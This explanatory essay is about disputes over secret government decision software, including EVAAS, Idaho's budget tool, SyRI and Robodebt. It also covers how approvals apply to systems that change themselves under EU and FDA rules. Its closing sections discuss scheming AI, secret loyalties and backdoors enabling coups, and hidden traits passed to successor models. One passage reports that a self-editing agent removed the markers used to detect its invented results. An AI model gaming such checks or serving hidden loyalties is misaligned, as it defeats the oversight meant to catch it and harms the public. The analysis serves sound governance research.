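From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in test results of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

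SAS kept the source code from the teachers and from the district, which did not check the scores or hire anyone to check them. The district had told teachers that it could not correct an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. A teacher who wanted to verify her own score therefore needed the data behind everyone else's. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Their expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still could not reproduce the scores.

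In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the claim that the teachers had no fair chance to contest their scores go to trial, but did not decide it. The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

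The district argued, much as Wisconsin had, that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge did not believe it, because the district's own documents included a target for removing low-scoring teachers. There was no such document in Loomis. Governments therefore have a reason to describe their software as advisory and avoid written targets, whatever their officials do in practice.

The district had stopped using EVAAS in 2016. The teachers' national union, AFT, reports in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers had no way to test or challenge them independently. The district also paid $237,000 towards legal costs. SAS did not have to disclose anything.

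### Disability care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho's health department limits what Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, will spend each year on home care for each adult with a developmental disability. An assessor fills in a form about the person's needs, and a "budget tool" converts the answers into a dollar amount. One woman's calculation started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements. In 2011 the department cut many budgets, by as much as 42 per cent according to a complaint quoted by Courthouse News.

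When lawyers asked how the department had reached the figures, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret, a lawyer in the case told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's Idaho branch sued in January 2012, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

Disclosure let experts find out how the department had built the tool, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho described their findings in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016). The department had started with 3,512 records but could use only 733, because the rest contained errors or gaps. One of those listed a budget of $24 million. Officials expected the tool to give 10 to 15 per cent of people too little money, but they had never checked how many it underpaid. Staff used to review contested budgets and raised 62 per cent of them, but the department abolished the reviews.

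The court held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. It ordered the department to improve the tool, test it regularly, give reasons when it refused an appeal, and make sure that every participant had someone competent to help. Nearly 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, and many could not read the letters, so a published formula would have been little use to them without a helper.

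An injunction restored about $30 million of care a year, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. To replace the tool, the state considered another assessment, whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The state asked the court to approve this restriction, arguing that the publisher might otherwise end its contract with the state's assessment company, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. The judge refused in 2023. In a passage that the ACLU of Idaho quotes, she wrote that a blanket ban on seeing the manual, even during an appeal, "defies logic". The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work, but the state still had no fair replacement in November 2025, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU of Idaho's accounts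 come from the winning side, but the court's findings support their main points.

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 the state gave the job to software that sorted people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The method came from academic researchers, so the problem was less commercial secrecy than the state's failure to explain what it was doing. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2018 a county judge struck down the rule that introduced the method, because the state had not properly announced the change when it invited public comment. The ruling was procedural, so it did not give people in other programmes a right to see the calculation. The state later adopted a different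 assessment.

### SyRI in the Netherlands

The Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication) to combine records on matters such as work, housing, taxes and benefits, and to flag people for fraud investigation. Its existence was public because parliament had passed a law authorising it, but the government kept the risk model and its indicators secret and did not have to tell people that SyRI had analysed their records. Civil-society groups, a trade union and two writers sued after campaigners learned that officials were using SyRI in poor neighbourhoods.

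In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque for anyone to verify that the intrusion was proportionate. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

The two sides also disagreed about whether SyRI could learn. The claimants said it used deep learning and data mining, and the government denied this. The court could not decide who was right because the government had not disclosed the model, but it noted that the law allowed such methods to be used later. Of all these cases, SyRI comes closest to the problem of a secret system that changes.

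### Robodebt in Australia

Because Robodebt averaged income over the year, it could produce false debts for people whose earnings varied. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the scheme would attribute A$1,000 of income to her in every fortnight of that year, including those when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government could then demand that she repay her benefits.

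Anyone could understand this rule, and many recipients worked it out from their letters. But the public did not know that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the plan was inconsistent with social security law. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals also ruled against averaging. Their decisions were private and the government did not appeal, so each ruling helped only the person who had challenged the debt, and the scheme continued for everyone else.

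In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no valid basis for the debt it had demanded from Deanna Amato. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in invalid debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Her recommendations included making government departments' algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny. The government repaid the money it had collected, settled a class action for A$112 million, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million.

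If the government had published the legal advice on Robodebt, experts would have learned much more than from the code, because they could work out most of what the code did from the letters.

### Two European rulings in 2025

The most useful recent decision on trade secrets concerned a private company, the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because the firm's automated assessment had rated her credit as poor. When she asked how the firm had reached this result, it cited trade secrecy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data.

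The court added that giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The firm might instead tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides what the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that a country may not decide such cases in advance.

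Spain's Supreme Court went further in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that the Spanish government owns. Electricity companies use it to check whether households qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation of journalists, concluded that BOSCO was refusing eligible people, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio the code. It reasoned that citizens need to be able to check software that determines their rights, and that the state's copyright in a program does not automatically outweigh this need.

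The Austrian ruling entitles a person to an explanation of her own case, while access to BOSCO's code lets Civio look for mistakes that affect everyone. But BOSCO's code contains the fixed legal criteria it applies. If a system learned its rule from data, its code would be much less informative without the model's weights.

### How a trade secret limits an appeal

Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's valuable information. No legislature passed it to limit appeals against the government. It has this effect through a series of ordinary decisions about buying software:

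1. An agency buys a licence to use a program and receives scores, but not the code or the weights.
2. The contract forbids the agency to share what it does receive.
3. A claimant appeals and asks how the program calculated her score.
4. The agency replies that it does not have the information or may not release it.
5. The appeal officer, who often has no power over the vendor, treats the score as correct unless the claimant can prove otherwise.

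When Houston's district refused the union's requests, it gave both of the replies in step 4. In Idaho, hearing officers would not order the department to produce an assessment booklet that helped determine people's budgets, because a publisher held the copyright. Participants could look at particular questions and answers but could not copy them or use the booklet at the hearing, where they had to prove the assessor had made a mistake.

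The Houston judge agreed that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its secrets, but he held that the district could not violate the Constitution to protect them. His remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho similarly held that the department, not the publisher, had to let people contest their scores. A vendor may therefore keep its secret, but the government may then be unable to use the product.

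Agencies could avoid the conflict by demanding access to the algorithm for appeals before they sign a contract, but vendors might then charge more or refuse to bid. After the Houston settlement, the president of the local union said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. If no vendor will or can meet such a standard, a government has to build its own system, as Spain did, or go back to having people make the decisions.

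### Whether openness helps people cheat

Governments often defend secrecy by saying that people will game a system they understand. The Dutch government argued that citizens would change their behaviour if they knew SyRI's indicators. The publisher of Idaho's booklet warned of "teaching to the test".

The fear of gaming is sometimes justified. If the benefits agency announced that it never checked claims below £500, it would soon receive many claims for £499. But a person can game a factor only if she can easily change it without changing what it is supposed to measure. Loomis could not reduce his number of past arrests. A claimant who reports her income correctly because she knows the agency compares it with her bank records is doing what the agency wants.

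Even a well-founded fear that people will game a system rarely justifies hiding it from everyone. The Idaho court weighed the publisher's losses against the chance that a small scoring error would cost a disabled person thousands of dollars. It concluded that participants could use the relevant pages at their hearings if an order forbade them to share the material. The publisher would lose little, because most of the booklet would stay confidential.

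In 2026, the law professors Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg proposed a way to tell sound claims of secrecy from self-serving ones. They treat the public as what economists call a principal, who wants something done, and the people who design, buy and run the software as its agents, who do the work but may have other interests. These agents may want to stop people from gaming the software or to hide bias, waste or careless work, and they make the same argument for secrecy in either case.

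Cofone and Strandburg therefore look at a system's mistakes for signs of the agent's motive. They ask how accurate the system is, whether it makes one kind of mistake much more often than the other, and whether its mistakes fall more heavily on some social groups. A strong imbalance of either sort creates a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the agency or vendor must then justify its secrecy. An agency might publish the characteristics of the training data and the main design choices, and show more sensitive details only to a court or an auditor.

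The benefits agency has a financial motive to err by suspending honest claims. It loses money when it pays a false claim but saves money, at least for a time, when it suspends an honest one. If it wrongly suspended 5 per cent of honest claims and missed only 0.5 per cent of false ones, the test would require it to explain the difference. It might have a good explanation, such as that caseworkers restored honest claimants' payments within a day.

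The agency would have to compare error rates, because raw counts can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 of its 100,000 claims are false and that it misjudges 5 per cent of both the false and the honest claims. It then misses 50 false claims and suspends 4,950 honest ones. The counts are lopsided even though the system is equally accurate for both groups. The suspensions still matter to the people who made those 4,950 claims, but the lopsided counts are poor evidence of a hidden motive.

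The test also depends on data the agency controls. The agency learns of a wrongful suspension only if the person appeals or a caseworker looks again, and of a false claim it paid only if somebody investigates claims the software approved. Idaho's officials could not have produced reliable figures because they had never looked. Somebody outside the agency would have to check a random sample of all claims before applying the test. With that check, the test is better than taking the agency's word, and nobody has to see the core algorithm first.

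### Who sued, and over what kind of software

These cases are a poor guide to how often secret government software goes wrong. People sued because they had lost something, knew or suspected that software was responsible, and found a lawyer or a campaign group. Systems that work well seldom lead to lawsuits, which makes secret software look worse than it is. But systems that nobody knows about do not lead to lawsuits either, and some of those may be worse than any that have gone to court. Idaho's figure of 62 per cent is limited in the same way, because it covers only budgets that somebody asked the department to reconsider.

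The software was also simple compared with a system that can improve itself. Robodebt divided annual income by the number of fortnights, and Idaho's tool added and subtracted fixed amounts. EVAAS was a more elaborate statistical model, but SAS's staff maintained it. Nobody showed that any of these systems had redesigned itself. Idaho's department even failed to recalculate its tool every year, as it knew it should. The cases are good evidence of how secrecy affects an appeal, but they provide very little evidence of what self-improvement adds, except by analogy.

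### When the version that refused her no longer exists

Suppose a benefits agency suspends a woman's payment in March and a tribunal hears her appeal nine weeks later. By then, the vendor has replaced the model nine times and kept no copies. Even with full power to inspect the core algorithm, the tribunal could not inspect the model that scored her claim.

She could still win if her payslips and bank records show that she was entitled to the money, because a tribunal that decides the case afresh can restore it without considering the software. This is the best route for most claimants, but it doesn't reveal why the model flagged her or whether it flagged thousands of others for the same bad reason. A government can also lose such appeals one at a time and keep the scheme, as happened with Robodebt, where the tribunal decisions were private.

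What else she could prove depends on the records that the agency and the vendor kept.

| Records that survive | What she could prove |
|---|---|
| Only the letter and her own papers | That she was entitled to the payment |
| The data the agency used and her score | That the agency had a fact wrong, such as her income |
| All decisions made that week | That the model suspended people like her unusually often, but not why |
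| A working copy of the model | Whether it really produced her score, and which changes to her data would have reversed it |
| The model, its training data and the vendor's test results | Whether the vendor had reason to know of a fault before it used the model |

Running her old claim through the current model would prove little. If the current model approved the claim, the vendor might have corrected a fault, or the model might now treat thousands of borderline cases differently. If it also flagged the claim, it might do so for a different reason. The vendor could try to rebuild the March model from its training data and code, but training usually involves random choices. Unless the vendor had recorded those too, the copy might score her differently.

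American courts have dealt with similar missing evidence. In *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), which the Houston judge followed, two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after laboratory tests found traces of cocaine in their urine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted their own tests. They could question the laboratory's director about his general methods, but a federal appeals court held that this was not enough and overturned the dismissals, because the tests were the only meaningful evidence against the controllers. If the score was the agency's only reason for suspending the woman's payment, she could argue that the missing model is like the missing samples.

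The agency could reply that the woman has her bank records and does not need the model. It could cite *California v. Trombetta* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court held that police did not have to keep breath samples from suspected drunk drivers, partly because the samples were unlikely to have helped the drivers and partly because the drivers had other ways to challenge the machine. This reply is reasonable if she disputes only her own entitlement, but it fails if she claims that the model discriminated against her, because her bank records cannot prove that.

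She might do better in the EU. The Court of Justice ruled in the Austrian case that people may ask for the principles actually applied to their data. This implies that a company can't answer a question about an earlier model by explaining its current one, but the case did not involve a deleted model and courts have yet to test the inference. Courts would not have to settle the question if companies kept verifiable records of each version.

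Without such records, the result depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the agency must prove that her claim was false, losing the model mostly hurts the agency, because its only evidence is an unexplained score. If she must prove that the score was wrong, the agency benefits from having let the vendor destroy the evidence with each weekly replacement of the model.

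## Whether an approval still holds after a system changes itself

Suppose that a regulator examined version 1 of the benefits agency's system in January and approved it. The vendor has replaced the model every week since then, so a year later the agency is running version 53. A claimant whose payment stops that week may ask whether anyone approved the software that stopped it. The answer depends on what the regulator approved, which could be:

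- the exact version it examined
- any version that stays within stated performance limits
- the process that produces new versions

### What an approval could cover

The table applies each view to a bug fix, a retrained model and a system that rewrites its own update rule.

| Change | If the approval covers the exact version | If it covers versions within limits | If it covers the process |
|---|---|---|---|
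| The vendor corrects code that misreads dates | It lapses | It stands if results stay within the limits | It stands if the process allows for repairs |
| Retraining keeps the average accuracy but moves the mistakes to another group | It lapses | It stands, unless that group has its own limit | It stands, unless the process includes a check for such shifts |
| The system rewrites its own update rule | It lapses, if the approved version included the rule | It stands until results break a limit | It lapses, because the approved process no longer exists |

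Approving an exact version gives the claimant the clearest answer, which is that nobody approved version 53, but it also slows repairs. If the software misreads some dates and suspends people who reported a new job on time, the vendor might correct the error in an afternoon but would need permission to install the fix. With a 90-day review, the agency would have to keep suspending these people for three months or switch the system off. By the time the regulator finished such a review, weekly retraining would have produced about 13 newer versions.

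Performance limits would let the vendor correct the dates at once, but they cover only what the regulator thought to measure. Suppose a tenth of claimants are self-employed. Version 1 wrongly suspends 1,000 honest people, 100 of them self-employed. A retrained model also wrongly suspends 1,000, but 600 of them are self-employed. If it misses the same number of false claims, its overall accuracy is unchanged, yet a self-employed person is six times as likely to lose a payment by mistake. A separate limit for the self-employed would catch this, but the regulator cannot set one for every group. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person define more than a million groups, ten times the number of claimants.

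Tschider, in *Beyond the "Black Box"* (2021), gives a reason to look at the process instead. She argues that the methods and processes used to create and maintain an algorithm determine how fair and safe it is. She proposes that developers deposit details of their training, processes and systems for outsiders to review, and that the results also be tested. Reviewing the process suits the agency's weekly retraining, because the vendor repeats the same steps 52 times a year. But a vendor can follow an approved process and still harm the self-employed if the process doesn't include a check for that harm.

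A system that can rewrite its update rule is harder to approve. The regulator could approve a second rule that governs changes to the first, but the system must then be unable to change the second. However many layers of rules there are, the system must be unable to change at least one of them, because otherwise there is no fixed rule for the approval to cover.

The regulator can combine these views. It could approve a process, forbid the system from changing the update rule, and require a new review whenever results pass certain limits. It would still have to decide what to compare each new version with.

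### How small changes add up

Suppose each weekly update reverses a random 0.5 per cent of the system's yes-or-no decisions. This figure is invented, and real systems may change more or less. The agency keeps 100,000 claims from January and runs them through every new version, to separate changes in the model from changes in people's lives. Each update changes 500 decisions, which looks minor.

Let q be the share of answers that each update reverses, and d(n) the share that differ from version 1 after n updates. An answer differs after the next update if it differed before and the update left it alone, or if it matched before and the update reversed it:

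d(n+1) = d(n) × (1 − q) + (1 − d(n)) × q

Since d starts at zero, this works out as

d(n) = (1 − (1 − 2q)^n) / 2

If each update reverses 0.5 per cent of decisions (q = 0.005), the share that differ after 52 updates (n = 52) is d, which is half of 1 − 0.99^52, or about 20 per cent. Version 53 would therefore decide about 20,000 of the 100,000 claims differently from version 1. Multiplying 0.5 per cent by 52 gives 26 per cent, which is too high because later updates undo some of the earlier reversals. By the end of even a 90-day review, about 6 per cent of the answers would already differ from those of the version under examination.

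Purely random reversals are unrealistic for this agency. It pays 98 per cent of claims, so most reversals would turn a payment into a suspension, and somebody would notice suspensions climbing from 2,000 to about 21,500. A vendor might instead hold suspensions at 2 per cent by having each update clear 250 suspended claims and suspend 250 others. The number of answers that differ from version 1 would then level off at about 3,900, but these would include nearly all the original suspensions. After six updates, the system would have cleared more than half of the first 2,000 people, and after a year it would suspend only about 40 of them. The agency's weekly report would show a 2 per cent suspension rate throughout.

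The total also depends on whether successive updates affect the same claims.

| How the updates are related | Answers that differ from version 1 after 52 updates |
|---|---|
| Each update reverses answers that no earlier update touched | 26,000 |
| Each update reverses 500 answers at random | About 20,350 |
| Each update clears 250 suspensions and adds 250, at random | About 3,900 |
| Each update reverses 500 answers at random among the same 5,000 borderline claims | About 2,500 |
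| Each update reverses the same 500 answers | None, because the last update restores them |

Every update in the table changes 500 answers, so a regulator who saw only the weekly figure could not tell these cases apart. A rule that no weekly update may change more than 2 per cent of answers would allow them all. If the regulator applied the same limit to differences from version 1, independent random changes would exceed it at the fifth update. Exceeding the limit should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, because version 1 will give wrong answers once the law or the common types of fraud have changed.

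In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe the same weakness in rules for the models that AI companies use internally. In their example, a company assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March its abilities may be quite different, but the company never had to report a change because it judged each adjustment immaterial. They do not measure how often this happens.

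### What counts as a new system in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits. The provider, usually the vendor, must carry out a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that, under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

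The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exemption for systems that keep learning. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change the definition of substantial modification, and its recitals mention no change to the exemption.

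The law therefore approves a process of change within limits. A vendor could retrain a system weekly for years under one assessment if it had described the retraining at the start and the results stayed within the limits of the original risk assessment. A system that rewrites its surrounding software is less likely to qualify. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which guides the reading of the Act, describes exempt learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It gives a change of software architecture as an example of what may require a new assessment.

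For benefits software, however, no authority examines version 1. Under the Act, the provider assesses its own system without an outside body, though the Commission can change this later. National authorities can examine the documentation afterwards. The provider therefore writes the list of permitted changes and judges whether it is acceptable.

CERRE, a think tank, points out that this lets providers choose strategically how broadly to write the first assessment. If the vendor wrote that retraining might move the suspension rate anywhere between 1 and 4 per cent, a rise from 2 to 3 per cent would be a predetermined change, and the 1,000 extra people without a payment would not trigger a new assessment. A range that wide ought to be hard to justify in a risk assessment, but the vendor itself judges whether the justification is good enough.

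The Act is also unclear about a model whose average accuracy stays the same while the people it harms change. CERRE thinks that retraining on new data may count as substantial if it alters accuracy for some groups, because this may affect compliance. It leaves open whether routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind, with slight shifts between groups, would count. The EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on this in June 2026, and CERRE suggests that they list changes that do and do not qualify. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included CERRE's paper. Such companies might gain from a narrow definition, although CERRE mainly asks for a clearer one.

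The agency could make a substantial modification itself, perhaps without realising it. In one of CERRE's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings to lower the score that a job applicant needs. This may change the risks to applicants, even though the code and training data stay the same. If lowering the agency's suspension threshold counted as substantial, the agency would become the legal provider and would have to assess the system. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor would then have to give the agency technical documentation, a list of known failures and access for testing. The agency could therefore end up knowing more about the system than an agency that had not altered it.

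### When the EU rules start to apply

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

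Systems already in use on those dates remain outside the rules unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs". Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The law does not specify whether retraining changes a system's design. If retraining doesn't, the agency could run about 139 more weekly models between December 2027 and August 2030 before anyone had to assess any of them.

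### Systems that learn from their own decisions

Caseworkers mostly investigate the claims that the benefits system flags, so the system's bias can grow as it retrains on their findings. Suppose two groups each submit 10,000 claims, of which 100 are false. If the system flags 1,000 claims from the first group and 100 from the second, and is no better than chance at picking out the false ones, caseworkers will find about ten false claims in the first group and one in the second. If the vendor then treats every claim that nobody investigated as honest, the next model will learn that the first group is ten times as risky and will flag even more of its claims.

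Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. A suitable measure for the agency would be to investigate some claims at random and train the system on the results. This costs money, because most random investigations find nothing wrong.

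A vendor could make only the changes on its predetermined list and still breach this duty, for example if the list allowed weekly retraining and a bias grew each time. Proving the breach would require data on who loses payments, which may include sensitive details such as ethnicity or health. The European Parliament and Council have now allowed organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that supply them, to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but the new provision does not oblige the agency to check for bias.

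Dutch tax officials used a learning algorithm to help assess childcare benefit claims. As Busuioc, Curtin and Almada recount in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022), the algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Wrongly accused families went bankrupt, and the state took thousands of children into foster care. When people challenged the system, officials replied that they could not see what information it had used. Such bias can come from a system's original design as well as from later learning, so the case is stronger evidence about secrecy than about learning from feedback.

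### Approving changes in advance in American medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already has a way to approve software that will change. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The table shows what each part might contain if the benefits agency's vendor had to write such a plan.

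| Part of the plan | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|
| The planned changes | Retrain the model weekly on recent cases, with the same inputs and objective |
| The method for developing, testing and introducing them | Run each new model on 10,000 investigated claims that the vendor never uses for training, and install it only if wrongful suspensions do not rise in any of 20 listed groups |
| An assessment of their effects | Mistakes may shift towards groups that are not listed, so caseworkers will investigate a random sample every month |

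If the FDA accepts a manufacturer's predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) suggests that this may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve over time. According to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

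An early example is Caption Guidance, which tells medical staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to take images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020. In its 2021 action plan for medical AI, the agency highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan for future modifications.

This method has a major advantage over the EU's treatment of benefits software, because FDA staff review the plan before the device goes on sale. It works best where a test gives a clear result. Cardiologists can tell from an ultrasound image whether it is good enough to use, but nobody can tell whether a benefits claim was rightly suspended without investigating the claimant. European law is less settled even for medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* describes the scope of the assessment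 rules as unclear for devices that continue to learn.

### Changes that nobody foresaw

A plan can list only the changes that its writers foresaw. This is a small problem for retraining, where each change resembles the last, but a serious one for a system that searches for its own improvements, because the search is meant to find changes that the engineers did not think of. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-editing coding agent, removed the markers that its researchers used to detect invented results, a change that no sensible plan would have listed.

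The vendor could write a very broad plan, such as "any change that improves accuracy on the test claims". Almost anything could then qualify, including a new update rule or a model that had only learned to do well on those claims. A narrow plan would limit what could change, but it would also slow the system down. The system could still search for any kind of change, but it could install only those listed in the plan, and a regulator would have to approve any others. If the regulator reviewed these one at a time and took 90 days over each, five changes would take 450 days. A system that found one every week would soon have a backlog that would take several years to review.

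The regulator might shorten the queue by testing only what a change affects. EU guidance on product rules already allows manufacturers to skip repeat tests on unaffected parts. With self-improving software, however, somebody first has to work out which parts a change affects, and a new update rule may affect all of them.

Even a foreseen change can have effects outside the system that its developer assessed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient. The first program's developer makes an update, allowed by its plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarm program now receives a different range of risk scores from the range it was tested on, and may become less reliable although nobody has changed it. The patient would then be less safe even though each program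 might still comply with its own approval.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when a system changes itself. The AI Act makes whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, which assumes that a person or company made the modification. CERRE sees a related difficulty with AI agents, because the rule for people who put ordinary software to a high-risk use fits badly when that use emerges from the agent's own behaviour. The law could hold the vendor responsible for every change its system makes to itself, including those nobody there chose. This would give the vendor a reason to restrict what the system can alter.

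### When outsiders cannot see the list

A claimant who wants to know whether the approval covers version 53 needs the list of permitted changes, a record of the changes the vendor made, and a reason to believe the record is complete. The EU's exemption requires the vendor to put the list in its technical documentation, which goes to authorities on request but not to claimants. If the core algorithm is secret, the record of changes will usually be secret too.

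The vendor could publish a summary of both, but outsiders could not check it. Busuioc and colleagues raised this objection to the transparency rules in the draft AI Act. A vendor that had installed an unlisted change could describe it as routine retraining.

If the list were published, a rival would learn almost nothing from the statement that the vendor retrains every week and never lets suspensions exceed 3 per cent. But claimants could hold the vendor to the part they can observe. If the agency reported suspensions of 4 per cent, everyone would know that the system had gone beyond its approval.

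Outsiders could also detect a breach of a published limit on changed answers by resubmitting the same test claims every week, if they had enough claims to estimate the share of changed answers reliably. But they could not tell what caused a change within the limit. Either ordinary retraining or the system's rewriting of its own update rule might reverse 500 answers in a week. To tell which had happened, an inspector would need the vendor's records of how it made version 53 and proof that the agency is running that version.

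## Hidden aims and whether they pass to later versions

An inspector with a complete record of how the vendor made version 53 might still not know whose interests the system serves. If version 1 favoured one group of claimants and nobody wrote down why, version 53 could favour the same group after 52 routine updates.

### Planted, ordered and accidental aims

Here, a system has an aim if it reliably steers towards some result in many different situations, even without anything like an intention. The aim is hidden if the people who rely on the system don't know about it. An engineer at the vendor could plant one in the benefits system, for instance by making it overlook false claims from members of his party. A minister could order one by telling the vendor to go easy on districts that voted for her. Training could also produce an aim that nobody wanted. If the vendor rewards the model whenever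 a suspension goes unchallenged, the model may learn to choose people who seldom appeal, such as those who cannot read the notices.

| Origin of the aim | Who knows about it | Where evidence might survive | Whom a forum could blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer planted it | The engineer and any accomplices | Training data and code | The engineer, and the vendor for poor supervision |
| A leader ordered it | The leader and whoever obeyed | Messages, contracts and meeting notes | The leader, and the staff who complied |
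| Training produced it | Nobody | The model's behaviour and weights | The vendor, for careless testing |

A hidden aim that developers did not intend is most worrying in a model that can plan. Stix and colleagues use the word "scheming" for AI that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not want. They warn that a company might unknowingly put such a model in charge of AI research, or even use it to replace the staff who study safety.

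### Secret loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use very advanced AI to seize control of a state. One danger is AI that openly obeys a single leader. In one scenario, a popular president demands that AI throughout the executive branch put presidential directives first, and goes ahead despite resignations and protests in the press. The public can see this happening, but a secretly loyal system would appear to serve its institution while working for somebody else.

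A secret loyalty is more flexible than a "backdoor", which is a fixed response to some rare input. A benefits system with a backdoor might approve any claim containing a certain reference number, whereas one with a secret loyalty would look for any way to help the person or group it served, including ways nobody had foreseen. Software that only produces a score has few opportunities to do this, but an agent that investigates claimants, writes to them and advises the minister has many.

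Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary of a secret loyalty is an executive at a leading AI company, ahead of government officials, senior employees and foreign states. In April 2025 they judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because it would take extensive work and the resulting deception would be crude. They expect this to become easier as AI takes over AI research. An executive with sole use of the best research model could have it do all the work, so no colleague would have to agree and few would be able to notice.

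A small secret team also makes a hidden loyalty harder to discover afterwards. Outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, and the company may refuse to show them the weights or the training data, citing security or trade secrets.

Other AI models in the company might detect and oppose the conspirators' first attempt to insert a secret loyalty. Detection tools will also improve, and a loyalty may require such unusual training that anyone who saw the data would recognise it. The first insertion is therefore probably the best chance to stop a secret loyalty. Once the company's internal models were loyal, they could help make their successors loyal. Vendors often build on another company's work, so many government systems might later derive from one such model.

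### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained in a 1984 lecture how a program can pass hidden features to its successors. His example was a compiler, which turns code that people can read into code that a computer can run. Programmers normally use the existing version of a compiler to build the next one. Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a master password whenever it built the program that checks users' passwords. It also added its secret features to every new compiler it built, so the readable code no longer had to contain them. A reviewer could check every line of the new compiler's readable code and find nothing wrong.

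An AI model that helps build its successor could have a similar effect. An inspector who read only the successor's training code would miss anything the older model contributed by writing training data, grading answers or designing tests.

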